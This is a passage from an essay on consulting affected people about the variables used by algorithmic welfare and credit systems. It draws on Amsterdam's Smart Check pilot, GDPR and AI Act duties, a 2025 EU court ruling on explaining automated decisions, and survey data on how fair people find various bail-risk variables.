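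The people consulted had no power to stop the project, although the city could and later did. The development team knew that it would have to cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council was never going to support Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group. If that was his view at the time, the consultation could improve the model but was unlikely to stop it.

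The elected city council had little influence at first either. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

Stopping the project did not give applicants a fair process, because the city returned to screening by caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. "Do not build it" is a more complete answer if the organisation must also say what it will do about its existing process.

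### The duty to seek people's views

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 35(9), it must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". Consulting them at this stage allows the organisation to remove a question before anyone has answered it. But the organisation initially judges whether consultation is appropriate, may protect its commercial interests, and does not have to follow the views it receives.

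Article 27 of the AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A welfare office or a lender using a high-risk system would therefore have to complete one. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect and what harm it could do. They do not have to list the variables they considered and rejected.

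Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require deployers to consult anyone when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The Act's preamble says only that they "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate (European Commission's *Recital 96*). The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) calls such engagement essential. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) argues that a meaningful assessment needs discussion with affected groups and a full record of the decisions, so that others can review them.

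The duty will apply to credit and welfare systems from 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line with the Act. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council also allowed organisations to reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and told the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for them, including an automated tool. In interviews for FRA (2025), the EU's rights agency found that many organisations that build or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights, so the questionnaire could help. But an organisation could fill it in without speaking to anyone affected.

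### What people can find out

When an organisation collects data from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell them why it wants the data, whether they have to provide it and what happens if they refuse. When it gets the data elsewhere, Article 14 requires it to disclose the categories of data and the source, normally within a month. Article 15 lets people request a copy of their data later. For decisions that a computer makes alone, all three articles also require "meaningful information about the logic involved".

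The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after the phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must explain the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result.

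For example, the lender could tell a refused applicant: "We estimated your chance of default at 13%, and our limit is 10%. If you had told us that a separation caused your missed payments, our estimate would have been 5%." The applicant can then correct the record and challenge the decision. The explanation also shows how the lender uses information about separation.

A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian court applied the ruling to a credit agency in May 2025. The agency had denied making automated decisions and described its purposes only in general terms, such as "providing credit information". The court gave it four weeks to explain its scoring and specify which data served which purpose, PPC Land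 reports. The person had complained in December 2018, more than six years earlier.

The Digital Omnibus could also make access harder by letting organisations reject more requests, or charge for them, when people abuse their GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

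Disclosure rights help people contest a decision but do not give them a say in choosing the variables. Applicants can learn which facts counted against them only after the organisation has collected and used those facts. They also do not learn which less intrusive variables it could have used instead.

### Which variables people consider fair

If organisations asked people which variables to use, people would not always agree. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire. Participants rated, from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair), how fair it was to use each kind to decide whether to grant a defendant bail. The table shows the answers of 196 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.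 Ratings of 1 to 3 count as unfair, 4 as neutral and 5 to 7 as fair.

| Information about the defendant | Average rating | Fair | Neutral | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% | 3% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% | 7% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% | 10% | 44% |
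| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 40% | 9% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 3.14 | 30% | 7% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% | 7% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 21% | 8% | 71% |

A majority considered five of the ten kinds of information unfair, although none was a direct question about race or gender. In a vote, four kinds would pass with a simple majority, three with a two-thirds majority, and only two if 90% had to agree.

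Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked participants to rate eight properties of each kind of information, such as whether it was relevant, reliable, private or within the person's control. In a preliminary survey, people gave relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict fairness ratings from the property ratings. It was right about 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk participants, compared with about 57% for always guessing "fair" and counting neutral answers as fair.

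One model worked well for most participants, which suggests that they reasoned in similar ways but disagreed about the facts. They disagreed most about causes, for instance whether someone's friends make them more likely to break the terms of their bail. Evidence might settle some of these disputes, but people may also judge a question irrelevant because they already dislike it. The researchers partly tested for this by asking another group only about the properties, and got similar answers.

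*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes survey research in which very liberal people considered the use of information in bail decisions less fair than very conservative people did. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reports that people found race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health status.

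These answers do not apply directly to decisions about loans or benefits. Health may seem relevant to a job placement but not to a mortgage. The bail survey also did not show participants how much each answer improved the prediction. Someone who rejects a question as irrelevant might accept it after learning that it prevents many wrongful detentions, or might still consider it unfair.

### A procedure for choosing variables

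The experience in Amsterdam and the surveys suggest a procedure that an organisation could follow:

1. **List the candidates.** Include coarser versions of each question, data the organisation already holds, and the option of using no model.
2. **Consult people before any collection.** Ask about the purpose, the candidate variables and which errors matter most. Agree on what result would end the project.
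3. **Measure the gain and the risk.** Use existing data where the law allows it, or a small pilot with volunteers. Report results for each group as well as the average.
4. **Consult people again.** Show them the results before asking every applicant for the data.
5. **Record a reason for each decision.** Explain why the organisation accepted or rejected each variable, including where it departed from the advice.
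6. **Publish the list and review it.** Set a date for the next review, and bring it forward if the model, the applicants or the use of the scores changes.

The second consultation is necessary because people can't weigh a benefit that nobody has measured. Van der Vliet and other members of the Participation Council wanted to know whether Smart Check would help or harm them. They gave their advice two months before the city first tested it on recent applications, so the city could not yet answer them well.

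The lender might publish a record like this one, which uses invented figures. Each gain is the number of wrong refusals that adding the variable prevents, and a wrong refusal again costs €2,000.

| Variable | People affected | Wrong refusals prevented | Value per person | Main risk | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a one-off event caused missed payments | 2,000 | 50 | €50 | Reveals that something went wrong | Accept, but ask only people with missed payments |
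| Whether that event was a separation | 2,000 | 10 more | €10 | A leak could endanger someone | Reject, because the panel values the harm at more than €10 |
| Postcode | 10,000 | 30 | €6 | Proxy for ethnicity | Reject, because it could put minority applicants at a disadvantage |
| Number of holidays | 10,000 | 2 | €0.40 | Reveals how people live | Reject, because the gain is too small |

The lender already has everyone's postcode, so rejecting it doesn't reduce the number of questions the lender asks, but recording the rejection commits the lender to keeping postcode out of the model. Someone who disagrees with a decision can challenge a particular figure or reason. The committee that reviewed 17 variables for Rotterdam gave reasons in a similar way. It accepted age, while Amsterdam's Participation Council considered year of birth discriminatory, so two careful bodies can disagree about almost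 the same variable.

Publishing a list also requires keeping it accurate. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, names broad kinds of data, such as income, assets and housing, instead of the 15 variables. It marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. These claims predate the pilot, although the city last changed the entry in September 2025. The city was much more open with journalists, giving them several versions of the model after a public records request.

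### Gaming the list

Applicants may use a published list of variables to manipulate their scores, and an organisation may object to disclosure for this reason. The risk depends on the variable. Nobody can change their year of birth, and a lender can check income against payslips. An applicant who pays off a debt to improve their score also becomes a safer borrower, so the lender has little reason to object. The risk is greatest with facts that are easy to invent and hard to check, such as the cause of a missed payment.

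Suppose all 2,000 applicants with missed payments learn that mentioning a one-off event lowers their score, and they all mention one. The answer no longer distinguishes reliable borrowers from others, and the gain in the table disappears. The lender could ask for proof, but proof might reveal the separation that the general question was meant to keep private. The lender should therefore test the question on people who know how their answers will be used.

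Publishing the names of the variables reveals less than publishing their weights and the threshold. A welfare office that fears fraud could publish the names and the reasons for using each variable, and give the remaining details to an independent auditor. Residents could still object to the use of year of birth. The office would still have to give explanations to people who have a legal right to them.

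### Who sits on the panel

A small panel can easily miss the people a variable affects most. If a group makes up 5% of welfare recipients, a randomly chosen panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of its members, while a panel of 100 has less than a 1% chance. Choosing representatives deliberately can fill such gaps, but they may not share the views of the people they speak for.

The bail survey has a similar problem. Of its Mechanical Turk participants, 57% were liberal and 51% had a degree, compared with 37% and 32% in a second sample of 380 people chosen to resemble the US population more closely. Both samples ranked the variables similarly, but people in the second agreed with each other less. A panel of similar people may therefore reach agreement more easily than the public would.

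A representative vote cannot make an unlawful use of data lawful, and its result can still be unfair. If 90% of applicants have no children, for example, they might approve a variable that reduces wrongful investigations of themselves but increases those of parents. The organisation could combine a large survey with interviews in the groups most at risk, and publish those groups' objections separately.

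### Consultation without power

Participation can also make a decision look more legitimate without changing it. Amsterdam consulted recipients, made some of the changes they wanted and continued with a project they had asked it to end. Publishing its reasons for rejecting their advice would have made the disagreement easier to see, but recipients would still have had no vote on whether the project continued.

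A veto would have prevented the pilot, but it would have let 15 unelected people overrule a city government and left applicants with caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. A more limited power seems easier to defend. If the panel advises against a model, the city could be required to suspend work until the elected council has read the advice and voted. In Amsterdam, that vote would have taken place in 2022, before the city tested the model on people whose benefits were at stake.

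Private lenders have no elected council, so a panel's power over them depends more on the law. A regulator could require a lender to answer the panel's objections in its impact assessment, and could examine the answers when someone complains. The lender would still make the final choice unless the regulator found the processing unlawful.

People who can influence which variables an algorithm uses may also have no say in its purpose. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That model might need some of the same sensitive data, but a false positive could lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.
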